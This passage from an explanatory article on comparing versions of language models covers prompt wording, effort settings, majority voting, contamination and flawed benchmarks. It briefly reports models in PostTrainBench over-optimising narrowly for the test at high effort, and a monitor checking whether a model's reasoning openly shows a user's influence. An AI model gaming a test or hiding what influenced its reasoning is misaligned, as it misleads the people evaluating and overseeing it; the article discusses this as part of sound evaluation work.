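The effect of the one-line system prompt also depended strongly on the model. With the same reviewing instructions, adding the prompt lowered Opus 4.6's share of favourable ratings by 25 points but left all 24 of Opus 5.5's ratings unchanged. A tester who tried it only on Opus 5.5 would have concluded that the software's hidden prompt made no difference.

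Guo also tested whether the newer version was more severe because it found more fault with the papers or because it judged the same faults more harshly. Guo removed the scores and any recommendation from each version's critiques, then had both versions rate both sets without seeing the papers. This is another crossed test, with the writer of the critique as one factor and the scorer as the other. The table gives the share of favourable ratings on 57 papers.

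| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques by Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Critiques by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

Replacing the older version's critiques with the newer one's lowered the share by 25 points under one scorer and 37 under the other, or 31 on average. Replacing the scorer raised it by 13 points on average. Opus 5.5 therefore scored a given critique more leniently, and its severity came largely from the critiques it wrote.

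After Guo had another model rewrite the critiques in neutral language, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Across 79 papers, the neutral wording reduced the effect of the critiques from 35 points to 24, so tone explained part of that effect. The effect of which model does the scoring is less certain. In a test on 22 papers that the scorers could read alongside the critiques, Opus 5.5 became the harsher scorer by 14 points, while the effect of the critiques remained at 36.

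The experiment measured severity, and a harsher reviewer isn't necessarily more accurate. Human reviewers had given favourable ratings in 31% of their reviews, a share between those of the two versions under the standard prompt. Guo also asked each model where a paper ranked among all submissions. On the main sample, the rankings correlated with the human ratings at 0.44 for Opus 4.6 and 0.43 for Opus 5.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The newer version was much harsher, but its rankings matched the human ratings about as closely as the older version's did. Guo has registered tests against the conference's decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

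Instructions can also affect how much a user loses in an upgrade. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used two grading prompts to have successive versions in six model families judge how relevant documents were to search queries. In nearly every family, upgrades lost more of the older version's correct judgements when the prompt included a rubric than when it didn't. A company that tested an upgrade with one prompt would have learned little about whether it was safe to upgrade with the other.

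### How much wording matters

The instructions in these tests differed in content, but models can also respond to differences that a human reader would ignore. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) wrote rules for generating prompt formats that differ in layout but not in meaning. Their search procedure, FormatSpread, estimates a model's best and worst scores among these formats. They proposed the range between these scores as a measure of sensitivity, and on some tasks it reached 76 points.

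Later models showed similar effects. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models worked examples before each question and changed only the character that separated the examples. Across 30 characters, the gap between the best and worst scores on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, was 18 points for a small Llama model and 29 for a small Gemma model. By choosing the character, the researchers could put any of the compared models in first place. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?".

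A range of this kind exaggerates the usual risk, because it depends on the two most extreme results and tends to grow as the tester adds formats. GPT-4o averaged 69% over the 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 9 points, which is still larger than most of the differences companies announce between versions.

Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with 12 wordings of each benchmark's instructions. Under an older automatic scoring method, one Gemma model's scores on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across the wordings. When an AI model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The agreement between rankings of four models under different wordings also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 means the same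 order. On competition mathematics, a carefully written program that recognised equivalent answers gave scores about as stable as the AI judge's.

The total score can stay stable even when results on individual questions change. When people graded a sample of the answers by hand, 73% of the questions had the same result under all 12 wordings, and the wording changed the result for the other 27%.

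*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs, found the same pattern. GPT-4o answered 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times under each wording. On one question, the share of right answers differed by 61 points between "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question". On another, it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. These were the largest gaps in either direction among the 198 questions, but with 100 tries per wording, chance would rarely produce a gap above 25 points. Across the whole set, the differences almost cancelled out.

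An instruction on how to format the answer had a more lasting effect. Without it, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 tries fell by 8.6 percentage points. The share it got right in most tries hardly changed, so the instruction seems to have affected the model's consistency more than its ability to work out the answers.

Recent reasoning models may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. The first contained only the question, the second told the model it was an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the third allowed only the letter of the answer. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores this high leave little room for a prompt to improve them, although a bad prompt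 could still have lowered them.

A small test can show a prompt effect that a larger one doesn't. On 77 questions, one of Ku's weakest models, a small Llama-based one, scored 53% with the bare question and 70% when it could give only a letter. That 17-point gap disappeared on the 1,037 questions, where the same two prompts gave 63.2% and 62.7%.

To guard against a wording that happens to favor one version, a tester can write perhaps ten equivalent wordings before seeing any results, run both versions with each, and calculate the new version's lead separately for every wording. A lead that averages 4 points and appears with nine of the ten wordings is much better evidence than a 4-point lead with only one wording. This doesn't have to take extra tries, since a tester with a budget of ten per question can use each wording once instead of one wording ten times.

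### The same prompt for both or the best prompt for each

A comparison can give both versions the same prompt, or it can give each version the prompt that suits it best. People defend both methods as fair, but the two methods can produce different winners. When Aali and colleagues used each model's best result from five ways of prompting, the ranking of the models changed on five of seven benchmarks. The average gap between the top two, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, shrank from 6 points to 3. On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the gap between them grew from 0.6 points to 4.3.

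Giving both versions the same prompt, to isolate the model's effect, puts the new version at a disadvantage if developers spent a year adjusting that prompt to the old one. OpenAI's *Model guidance* advises developers to treat GPT-5.5 as "a new model family to tune for, not a drop-in replacement" for two earlier models. The company explains that older prompts often spell out each step because earlier models needed the help, and that such detail can make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. OpenAI has an interest in this advice, since it lets the company blame old prompts when an upgrade disappoints, and the guide gives no scores to support it.

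Instructions written for an old model may not handicap a new one, so the effect has to be tested rather than assumed. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a move from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite in which the old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new model. Neither manual nor automatic adaptation produced a clearly better prompt. Some automatically tuned prompts reduced errors on the basic test by making the model answer "I don't know" more often, but accuracy fell on a second set of questions.

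Two models can also respond differently to the same instructions. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 models for a final answer without any working. On GSM8K, some never wrote more than a few words, while others always did, and many of the longer answers contained reasoning. The request was meant to put all the models under the same conditions, but it stopped only some of them from reasoning in writing.

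One study measured how much each model gained from step-by-step reasoning compared with answering directly. Rewording the one sentence that asked for a direct answer changed which of two models gained more in 13% of pairs. When the researchers instead wrote the start of the answer and cut the model off after a few words, the result changed in 1% of pairs. A comparison of two chatbot versions therefore needs to check the length of the answers as well as the wording of the prompt.

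The argument for testing each model with its best prompt is that companies adjust their prompts before they put a model to work. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) used automatic methods to tune the instructions for five models on eight tasks. The models' ranking before tuning was a poor guide to their ranking afterwards, with an average correlation of 0.23. With only five models, a few small differences can change the ranking, and the researchers did not repeat the tuning to see how much its results varied. All five models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model. Aali and colleagues found that the one reasoning model they tested gained 2.3 points from its best prompt, while the others gained between 4.8 and 12.6. Most of the overall improvement came from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which reasoning models do without being asked.

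Tuning prompts makes a comparison fair only if both versions get the same amount of tuning. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search engines, and found that giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults was enough to change the rankings. The same thing happens when a company spends weeks adjusting the prompt for its new model but runs the old one with the prompt it already had.

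Tuning the prompt can also make a version look better by chance. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right on average with each of 20 prompts. On a test of 100 questions, the best of the 20 would score about 78% by luck, if the results varied independently. The tester should therefore try the same number of prompts for each version, choose the best prompt for each on one set of questions, and report the scores those prompts get on another set.

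The right rule depends on the claim. The table applies four possible rules to the invented scores from the start of this section.

| Rule | Claim it can support | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions for both | Replacing the model in an existing product, with nothing else changed, gives more right answers | 64 − 60 = 4 |
| New instructions for both | The new model does better under these particular instructions | 72 − 66 = 6 |
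| Best instructions for each | A developer who tunes the prompt can get more from the new model than from the old one | 72 − 66 = 6 |
| The instructions each was sold with | Users of the product get more right answers | 72 − 60 = 12 |

The second and third rules agree here only because the new instructions happen to suit both models. A lead that holds across many shared prompts is much stronger evidence about the model itself than a lead under one prompt. In the last row, a subscriber would still get 12 more points, even though the company could have delivered 6 of them by changing the old model's instructions.

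## How much thinking time each version gets

More thinking time, like better instructions, can raise a score without any change to the model. If a new version thinks twice as long as the old one by default, part of its lead may come from the extra thinking, and the old version might have done as well if it had been set to think longer.

### Why longer thinking helps

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Because each token affects the later ones, the model can build on intermediate results. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that leads to good results more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), this training teaches the models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

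Suppose a puzzle has six steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will solve the whole puzzle in 53% of tries (0.9^6). If it then checks its work and corrects half of its errors, it gets each step right 95% of the time and solves the whole puzzle in 74% of tries. A second check that halves the remaining errors raises the score to 86%, and a third raises it to 93%. Each check uses about as many tokens as the one before but improves the score by less. In practice, the gains may level off sooner, because a model that has misread the question or doesn't know a fact can repeat the same error every time it checks.

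OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives an example of these diminishing returns. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in 55 fields, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 13.1 points at its best and by 11.4 points at medium effort, so its best score was only 1.7 points above its score at medium.

The price of an answer can rise much faster than its quality. Willison (2026) sent the same request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle to three GPT-5.6 models at six effort levels. The cheapest answer, from Luna with no thinking, cost 0.71 cents. The most expensive, from Sol at maximum effort, cost 48.55 cents, 68 times as much. Sol costs five times as much per token as Luna, and its answer used about 14 times as many tokens.

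### Curves instead of single scores

In this invented example, the old version thinks for 10,000 tokens per question by default and the new one for 20,000.

| | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% (default) | 75% |
| New version | Not tested | 74% (default) |

At the default settings, the new version scores 4 points higher. When both use 20,000 tokens, it scores 1 point lower, so these results don't suggest that it reasons better. A subscriber who never changes the settings gets more right answers after the upgrade, but the company could have achieved slightly more by raising the old version's default.

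A tester can avoid this mistake by running each version at every effort level it offers, with the same questions and instructions. The tester then plots each run on a graph, with the average number of reasoning tokens per question on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis, and joins each version's points with a line. Because returns diminish, the graph is easiest to read if each doubling of tokens takes up the same distance. The vertical gap between the lines shows how much more accurate one version is with the same number of tokens, and the horizontal gap shows how many fewer tokens it needs for the same accuracy. Cost or waiting time can replace tokens on the horizontal axis.

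Two versions rarely use the same number of tokens, but the tester can estimate their scores at the same count from the lines. On a doubling scale, the halfway point between 10,000 and 20,000 tokens is about 14,100, where the old version would score roughly 72.5%. Extending a line beyond the tested settings is risky because the curve may flatten or fall there.

The lines can also cross. If the new version scored 72% at 10,000 tokens, it would lead by 2 points on the smaller budget and trail by 1 on the larger. Neither version would then be better overall, and anyone reporting the result would have to say which budget they meant.

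Suppose instead that the new version scores 75% at 10,000 tokens, which the old version reaches only at 20,000. A table of best scores would show no progress, but the new version is more efficient, because it reaches the same score with half the tokens. Users get equally good answers sooner, and the same budget pays for more of them. At 10,000 tokens each, the new version is also 5 points more accurate. The result doesn't show that the new version can solve problems the old one can't, because the old one gets as many right with more tokens. To show that, the new version would have to beat the old one's best score at any setting.

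OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 both to succeed at tasks and to take a more direct path through them, according to its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 83.3%, close to GPT-5.5's 84.4%, at less than half the estimated cost. Luna's low price per token may explain much of that saving, so the result is better evidence of a cheaper product than of more direct reasoning.

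### The effort curves for GPT-5.6

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI plotted many results as curves across effort levels because a single score doesn't show how much effort it took. Some of the comparisons with GPT-5.5 are good evidence that the newer model didn't score higher just by working longer. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can develop known flaws in a JavaScript engine into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 47.9%. The two models used a comparable number of output tokens, so extra tokens can't explain the 25.6-point gap.

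The results table in OpenAI's launch post compares two models that had different time limits on another cybersecurity benchmark, ExploitGym. It lists best pass rates of 15.1% for GPT-5.5, which had two hours, and 33.7% for Sol, which had six, but it doesn't give the time limits. The text of the post gives them and reports that Sol reached 24.9% with two hours. Sol's lead was therefore 9.8 points when both models had two hours, compared with 18.6 points in the table. Unless GPT-5.5 would have gained nothing from four more hours, the table overstates the difference between the models.

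The length of the reasoning can affect other measurements too. OpenAI tested whether a monitoring model could tell from the reasoning alone that a user's suggested answer had influenced a moral judgement. This was harder with Sol than with GPT-5.5, but Sol also wrote less on these questions. The gap narrowed substantially when OpenAI compared pieces of reasoning of similar length, so much of the apparent difference in openness was due to length.

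In one test reported in the system card, the UK's AI Security Institute had the models solve mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. It measured the difficulty they could handle in minutes of working time, and found 3.6 minutes for Sol and 2.3 for GPT-5.5. Longer written reasoning therefore can't explain the gain. However, the test covers only short problems, and ChatGPT subscribers mostly want help with longer ones.

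### OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.2

If a company changes how long a model thinks at a given setting, results from different weeks are no longer comparable, even for the same model. OpenAI added a control for thinking time to ChatGPT in September 2025. According to its announcement, as reposted by Devicebase, Standard was the default, Extended gave the model longer to think, and Pro users could also choose Light or Heavy.

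On 10 January 2026 OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The update also unintentionally lowered Extended. On 3 February OpenAI made another small cut to Standard, and the next day it restored Extended to its earlier level. OpenAI doesn't give the size of these changes in tokens or seconds.

For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended for their hardest questions got less thinking than before. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 at Extended on 20 January and again on 10 February might have concluded that OpenAI had improved the model, although it had only undone a mistake. The cuts to Standard remained. GPT-5.4 Thinking came out on 5 March, so anyone who compared it with GPT-5.2's Standard results from late February was comparing it with a model whose default thinking time OpenAI had lowered twice in two months.

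Choosing the same label for both versions wouldn't have ensured equal thinking time. OpenAI warns that thinking time is "not directly comparable across different models", because it tunes each model separately. A fixed effort value in the API doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of thinking either. OpenAI notes in the system card that the length of a model's reasoning can change during training even when the requested effort stays the same.

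In July 2026 there were reports that OpenAI had lowered a hidden effort value for GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. OpenAI's release notes for that month mention no such change, so the reports remain unconfirmed. But the lack of an entry is weak evidence against them, because OpenAI's model release notes describe the cuts of 10 January only under 4 February.

Regular measurements would be better evidence than rumours or release notes. A tester who uses the API can send the same 50 questions every week at the same setting and record the reasoning tokens. If the average falls from 12,000 to 8,000 between two weeks, the model is thinking less, even if its label hasn't changed. ChatGPT users can only time the answers, and a busy server can slow those down even when the model does no extra thinking.

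### What to hold equal

Testers can match two versions by label, tokens, cost or time. Each choice suits a different claim.

| Held equal | Claim it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Users who leave the setting alone get more right answers | The same label can mean different amounts of thinking |
| Tokens | The model gets more out of the same amount of thinking | A token from a larger model takes more computation |
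| Cost | Customers get more right answers for their money | The company can change its prices without changing the model |
| Time | Users get more right answers for the same wait | Speed depends on the servers and on parallel work |

Matching versions by the label on their thinking setting can make a new version look better just because the company raised the default thinking time, or look worse because the company lowered it, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026.

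Cost depends on decisions that have little to do with reasoning. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens and Luna cost $6, so a tester who matched the two by cost would let Luna write five times as much. A price cut would have immediately moved either model's curve to the left. The cost of running a model can also fall while the model stays the same. OpenAI reduced its serving costs by 20% by improving the software that runs the model's calculations on its chips. It also made token generation more than 15% more efficient by improving a small helper model that drafts several tokens at once for the main model to check.

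OpenAI ran ExploitGym on a faster, internal version of its API, then converted the times to public API speeds. Some converted times exceeded the two-hour and six-hour limits, although the actual runs had stayed within them. A customer using the public API with the same limits would have got less thinking from the same model, and perhaps a lower score.

Parallel work makes time an even less reliable measure of effort. GPT-5.6 has an "ultra" setting that by default runs four agents at once, each a copy of the model working on part of the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work with a computer's command line, ultra raised Sol's score from 88.8% to 91.9%. OpenAI counted the tokens and costs of all the agents but measured waiting time from the main agent alone. The model therefore appears both better and faster when its score is plotted against time. Plotting the score against tokens includes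 the extra agents' work.

To test whether one model reasons better than another, it is usually best to compare them at equal tokens, as long as they are similar in size and the count includes every parallel agent. Companies seldom publish the size of their models, so it makes sense to plot results against cost too. A new version that leads at equal tokens but trails at equal cost may simply be a larger model. OpenAI's cost and time figures are estimates from offline simulations, and the company warns that real results may vary substantially.

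When matching thinking budgets, it is fairer to let each version finish at several effort levels and compare the tokens it actually used than to cut it off at a set limit. If a model would have used 20,000 tokens and the tester stops it at 10,000, it may not have written an answer, and its score will reflect the interruption. Maximum budgets are a poor substitute for counts of tokens used, because a model with 16,000 available may use only a few thousand on an easy question.

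### What the step from GPT-4o to o1 was worth

These methods work only if the old version has an effort setting, and GPT-4o didn't have one. OpenAI then introduced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and o1 did far better on common science and mathematics benchmarks. Almost a year later, the research group Epoch AI tried to express the gain in terms of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. More training compute generally brings higher scores, so Epoch asked how much more GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

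Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much training compute a GPT model would need to match o1's score. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the estimate was roughly nine times GPT-4o's training compute, although OpenAI most likely used less than 20% more compute to train o1 than to train GPT-4o.

The figure combines two changes, because o1 was trained differently and also thought for longer on each question. Epoch could partly separate them for Anthropic's models, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking. Epoch assumed that this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The total gain was again equivalent to about ten times the training compute, with a range from 1 to 100 times, and training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The two factors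 multiply, so each would be about 3.2.

Some of the gain credited to training may come from writing more, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking. Extended thinking then increased its output by a further factor of 10 to 20.

Epoch calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had few data points, some of the models may have seen the test questions in training, and it ignored other improvements in training methods, which may have made the estimate too low. The number nine is best read as meaning only that the effect was large. For comparing versions, the split between thinking time and training is more useful than the total. Someone who tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet against its successor with extended thinking switched on would have measured a gain that came about equally from thinking time and the new training.

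### A majority vote for the old version

A tester can use more tokens on an old version, even if it has no effort setting, by asking each question several times, in a new chat each time, and taking the most common answer. If the new version uses five times as many tokens per question, the old one can answer each question five times with the same total. If the new version beats a single answer from the old one but not the most common of the five, its lead may come from the extra tokens.

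The car wash puzzle is a simple example of how voting works because it allows only two answers. GPT-5 got it right in seven of ten tries. If its chance of being right is 70% and the tries are independent, a majority of five answers will be right 84% of the time, and a majority of 15 will be right 95% of the time. Voting makes a model more likely to give its usual answer, so a model with a 30% chance of being right would fall to 16% with five votes.

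For this reason, the effect of voting on a whole benchmark is hard to predict from the average score, and the tester has to run the vote to find out. Suppose an old version is right 60% of the time on every question in a two-choice test. A majority vote over five answers would raise its score to 68%. Now suppose it is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the other half, which still averages 60%. The same vote would raise the easier half to 94% but lower the harder half to 32%, for an overall score of only 63%. Voting often works better when a question has many possible wrong answers, as in arithmetic, because the errors are spread out and the right answer can win with less than half of the votes.

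Another set of invented scores shows how the baseline would change a conclusion. The old version gets 66% with one try of 4,000 tokens, and the new one gets 74% with 20,000, an apparent lead of 8 points. With a vote over five such tries, the old version also uses 20,000 tokens and reaches 71%. So 5 of the 8 points were available without a new model, and the new version leads by 3 points when both use the same number of tokens.

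The tester should not count a question as solved just because one of the five answers was right. A model that is right 30% of the time has an 83% chance of getting at least one of five answers right, but only a 16% chance of getting most of them right. A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the five is right. Counting any success makes sense only when something else can check the answers, such as a program that tests computer code.

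Voting also has limits as a substitute for longer thinking. It needs short answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays. And each try starts from nothing, whereas a model that thinks for 20,000 tokens in one try can build on its earlier steps. A vote may therefore understate what an old version could do with more time. If the old version has a higher effort setting, the tester should try both that setting and voting, and use the better result as the baseline.

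### Where longer thinking adds little

When Epoch AI compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models, scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks. On most of the others, they improved by more than 5 points. The benchmarks without improvement included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. OpenAI had also reported minimal gains in personal writing and editing for the first version of o1.

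Epoch suggests that reasoning helps most where a program can easily check the answers, because companies can train models more effectively on such tasks. That doesn't explain why reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, a test of creative answers to open questions, where they even beat GPT-4.5, a model known for its writing. Benchmarks mostly use tasks with checkable answers, so the share of everyday requests that gain nothing from longer thinking may well be higher than 10%.

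More thinking can also make results worse. In PostTrainBench Lite, a model has five hours to improve a small open model's score on a benchmark. OpenAI found that at higher effort levels, both GPT-5.6 and earlier models sometimes optimised too narrowly for the test and so did worse. A tester who runs every version only at its maximum setting may therefore compare one version's best score with a score that another version would have beaten at a lower setting.

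A flat curve can be useful evidence. If the old version scores 60% at both 5,000 and 40,000 tokens, while the new one scores 68% at 20,000, then longer thinking alone can't explain the new version's lead, because the old version did no better even with twice as many tokens as the new one.

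## Choosing questions that test reasoning

Even when both versions get the same instructions and thinking time, the questions can favour one version or hide a real difference. The newer version may have been trained on them, they may be so easy or so hard that both versions get the same score, or they may be answerable without reasoning.

### Why contamination favours the newer version

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Much of that data comes from the web, where a published benchmark soon turns up in papers, code collections and forum posts. Suppose a benchmark comes out in January 2026. If the old version's training data end in October 2025 and the new version's in April 2026, only the new version could have been trained on it. If both sets of data end after January, copies and worked answers have still had more time to get into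 the newer set.

Suppose both versions can work out 60% of the questions, and the new one also remembers the answers to a quarter of the full set. The new version will score about 70%, and the extra 10 points will come entirely from memory, because it couldn't have worked out 40% of the questions it remembers (0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1).

Some models can recall parts of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each task, a model must fix a bug that programmers have already fixed, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce some of the published fixes or task descriptions, in places word for word.

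One task's hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model without that memory would probably have failed, however well it reasoned. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

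### Questions that are too easy, too hard or flawed

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. On 100 questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o both scored 95%, and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 96%. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the questions longer. For example, they added a second price cut and a discount for large bills to a question about the price of a phone call. With two such additions per question, GPT-4o mini scored 72.4%, GPT-4o 88.0% and o1-preview 94.0%. A tester who used only the original questions would have missed these differences.

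Benchmarks now saturate quickly. Deveci and Ataman found 25 benchmarks with no score of 80% or more, of which 15 dated from 2025, the year of their study, and eight from 2024. They also found that companies tend to drop a benchmark after their models do well on it, so two versions released a year apart may have few published scores in common.

The 80% threshold is arbitrary, and a benchmark can remain useful above it if the questions that models still get wrong are sound. Many of these questions in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why progress had slowed. It chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and others checked for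 features that the task description didn't mention.

At least 82 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI didn't review. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score about 84%. A version at 81% could gain very little by reasoning better, but could gain more by remembering what the flawed tests expected. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page of test results, although it had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%.

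Questions that are too hard also fail to separate versions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) presents 100 research-level mathematics questions from a workshop in May 2026. In the first round of tests, 41 of them were not solved by any model, so they could not help rank the models. Three rounds later, after many more tries and the release of newer models, only one question remained unsolved.

### Questions that a model can answer without reasoning

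A model can score well by guessing if some answers are much more common than others. For example, a 2023 test of recognising prime numbers contained only primes, so answering "yes" every time earned full marks.

To measure this effect, a tester can calculate the score a model would get by always giving the same answer. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of reasoning about images, compares models with this baseline. Among the models that ran on a provider's computers, raw scores ranged from 41.3% to 68.9%. After adjustment for the baseline, the range was 4.8% to 50.7%, so some of the weaker models did little better than guessing.

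One simple adjustment is to subtract the baseline from the score and divide the result by the share of questions the baseline gets wrong. With a baseline of 40%, a raw score of 70% becomes 50% (30 ÷ 60) and a raw score of 46% becomes 10% (6 ÷ 60).

Adjusting scores for guessing can also reverse a trend. *Geometric Parrots* has five levels of questions, and all 16 models had higher raw scores at the fifth than at the fourth. After adjustment, only three of the hosted models, including Claude Opus 5, did better at the fifth level. The other models' gains came mostly from answers that were easier to guess.

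### New and private questions

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to use questions written after both versions' training data ended. The tester looks up the two cut-off dates and discards every question written before the later date. GPT-6 Astra's cut-off was 30 April 2026, so the Leipzig questions from May probably qualify, unless some of them closely follow older papers. The table shows how many of the 100 questions several models solved.

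| Model | Release date in 2026 | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 41 |

Four months after the workshop, the test could still distinguish Opus 5.5 from Opus 5, but OpenAI's best models were already scoring near the maximum. GPT-6 Sol solved four fewer questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, but on a 100-question test, that gap could easily be due to chance.

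The number of questions solved also depends on the number of tries. In an earlier round, Claude Opus 4.7 had 20 tries at each question and solved 44 questions at least once, but only 15% of its tries were right. A comparison has to give both versions the same number of tries.

Once new questions are public, they can enter the training data of the next model, so a set that was a fair test of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may not be a fair test of their successors. To use questions for longer, a tester has to keep them private. OpenAI recommends this approach and gives the example of GDPval, a benchmark whose tasks professionals wrote privately. However, outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. Sending a question to a company's model also makes it less private, so it is safest to test both versions within a few days of each other.

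Other tests, such as the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, use tasks unlike anything in the training data. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how a resemblance to a known game could mislead the models. GPT-5.5 treated one game as the arcade game Breakout, when the player actually had to combine keys, and scored 0%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but the example shows why an unfamiliar task can reveal weaknesses that a familiar one would not.

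### Altered versions of known questions

Writing good new questions takes a lot of work. It is easier to alter existing ones so that a remembered answer no longer helps. The table shows a problem adapted from *GSM-Symbolic* and three ways to alter it.

| Form | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 190 |
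| New names and numbers | Mei picks 37 plums on Monday, 61 on Tuesday and twice Monday's number on Wednesday. How many does she have? | 172 |
| Irrelevant fact | The original, plus a remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average | 190 |
| Two problems chained together | The original, followed by: a shop sells all of Oliver's kiwis in bags of five at $3 a bag. How much does it earn? | $114 |

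To change names and numbers on a large scale, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. They replaced each name and number with a variable and limited the values so that counts of objects stayed whole numbers. They generated 50 variants of each question and tested 25 models on them. In another set, they added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. These are some of the scores.

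| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Changing the names and numbers in a problem barely affected GPT-4o's score, but adding irrelevant clauses lowered it by more than 30 points. In the kiwi problem, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such mistakes as evidence that the models were copying patterns from training data rather than reasoning.

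In March 2026 a forum post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), reported a new test of this well-known result with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. The models' scores again fell sharply. But when GPT-5.5 checked the clauses, it judged only 117 of them irrelevant. In one rejected clause, some baskets in a basketball game were later counted as two points instead of three, which could reasonably change the total. On the 117 remaining questions, the scores fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

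The post concludes that the original drop came from ambiguous questions, because readers assume that a detail is there for a reason. This is plausible for many of the clauses, but the filtering may also have removed fair questions. If language models tend to treat irrelevant details as relevant, a model that checks the clauses will reject the ones that best reveal this weakness. The second checker kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still too small to detect, which makes the conclusion more credible. A stronger check would be to have people solve the questions and keep only those on which nearly all of them agree.

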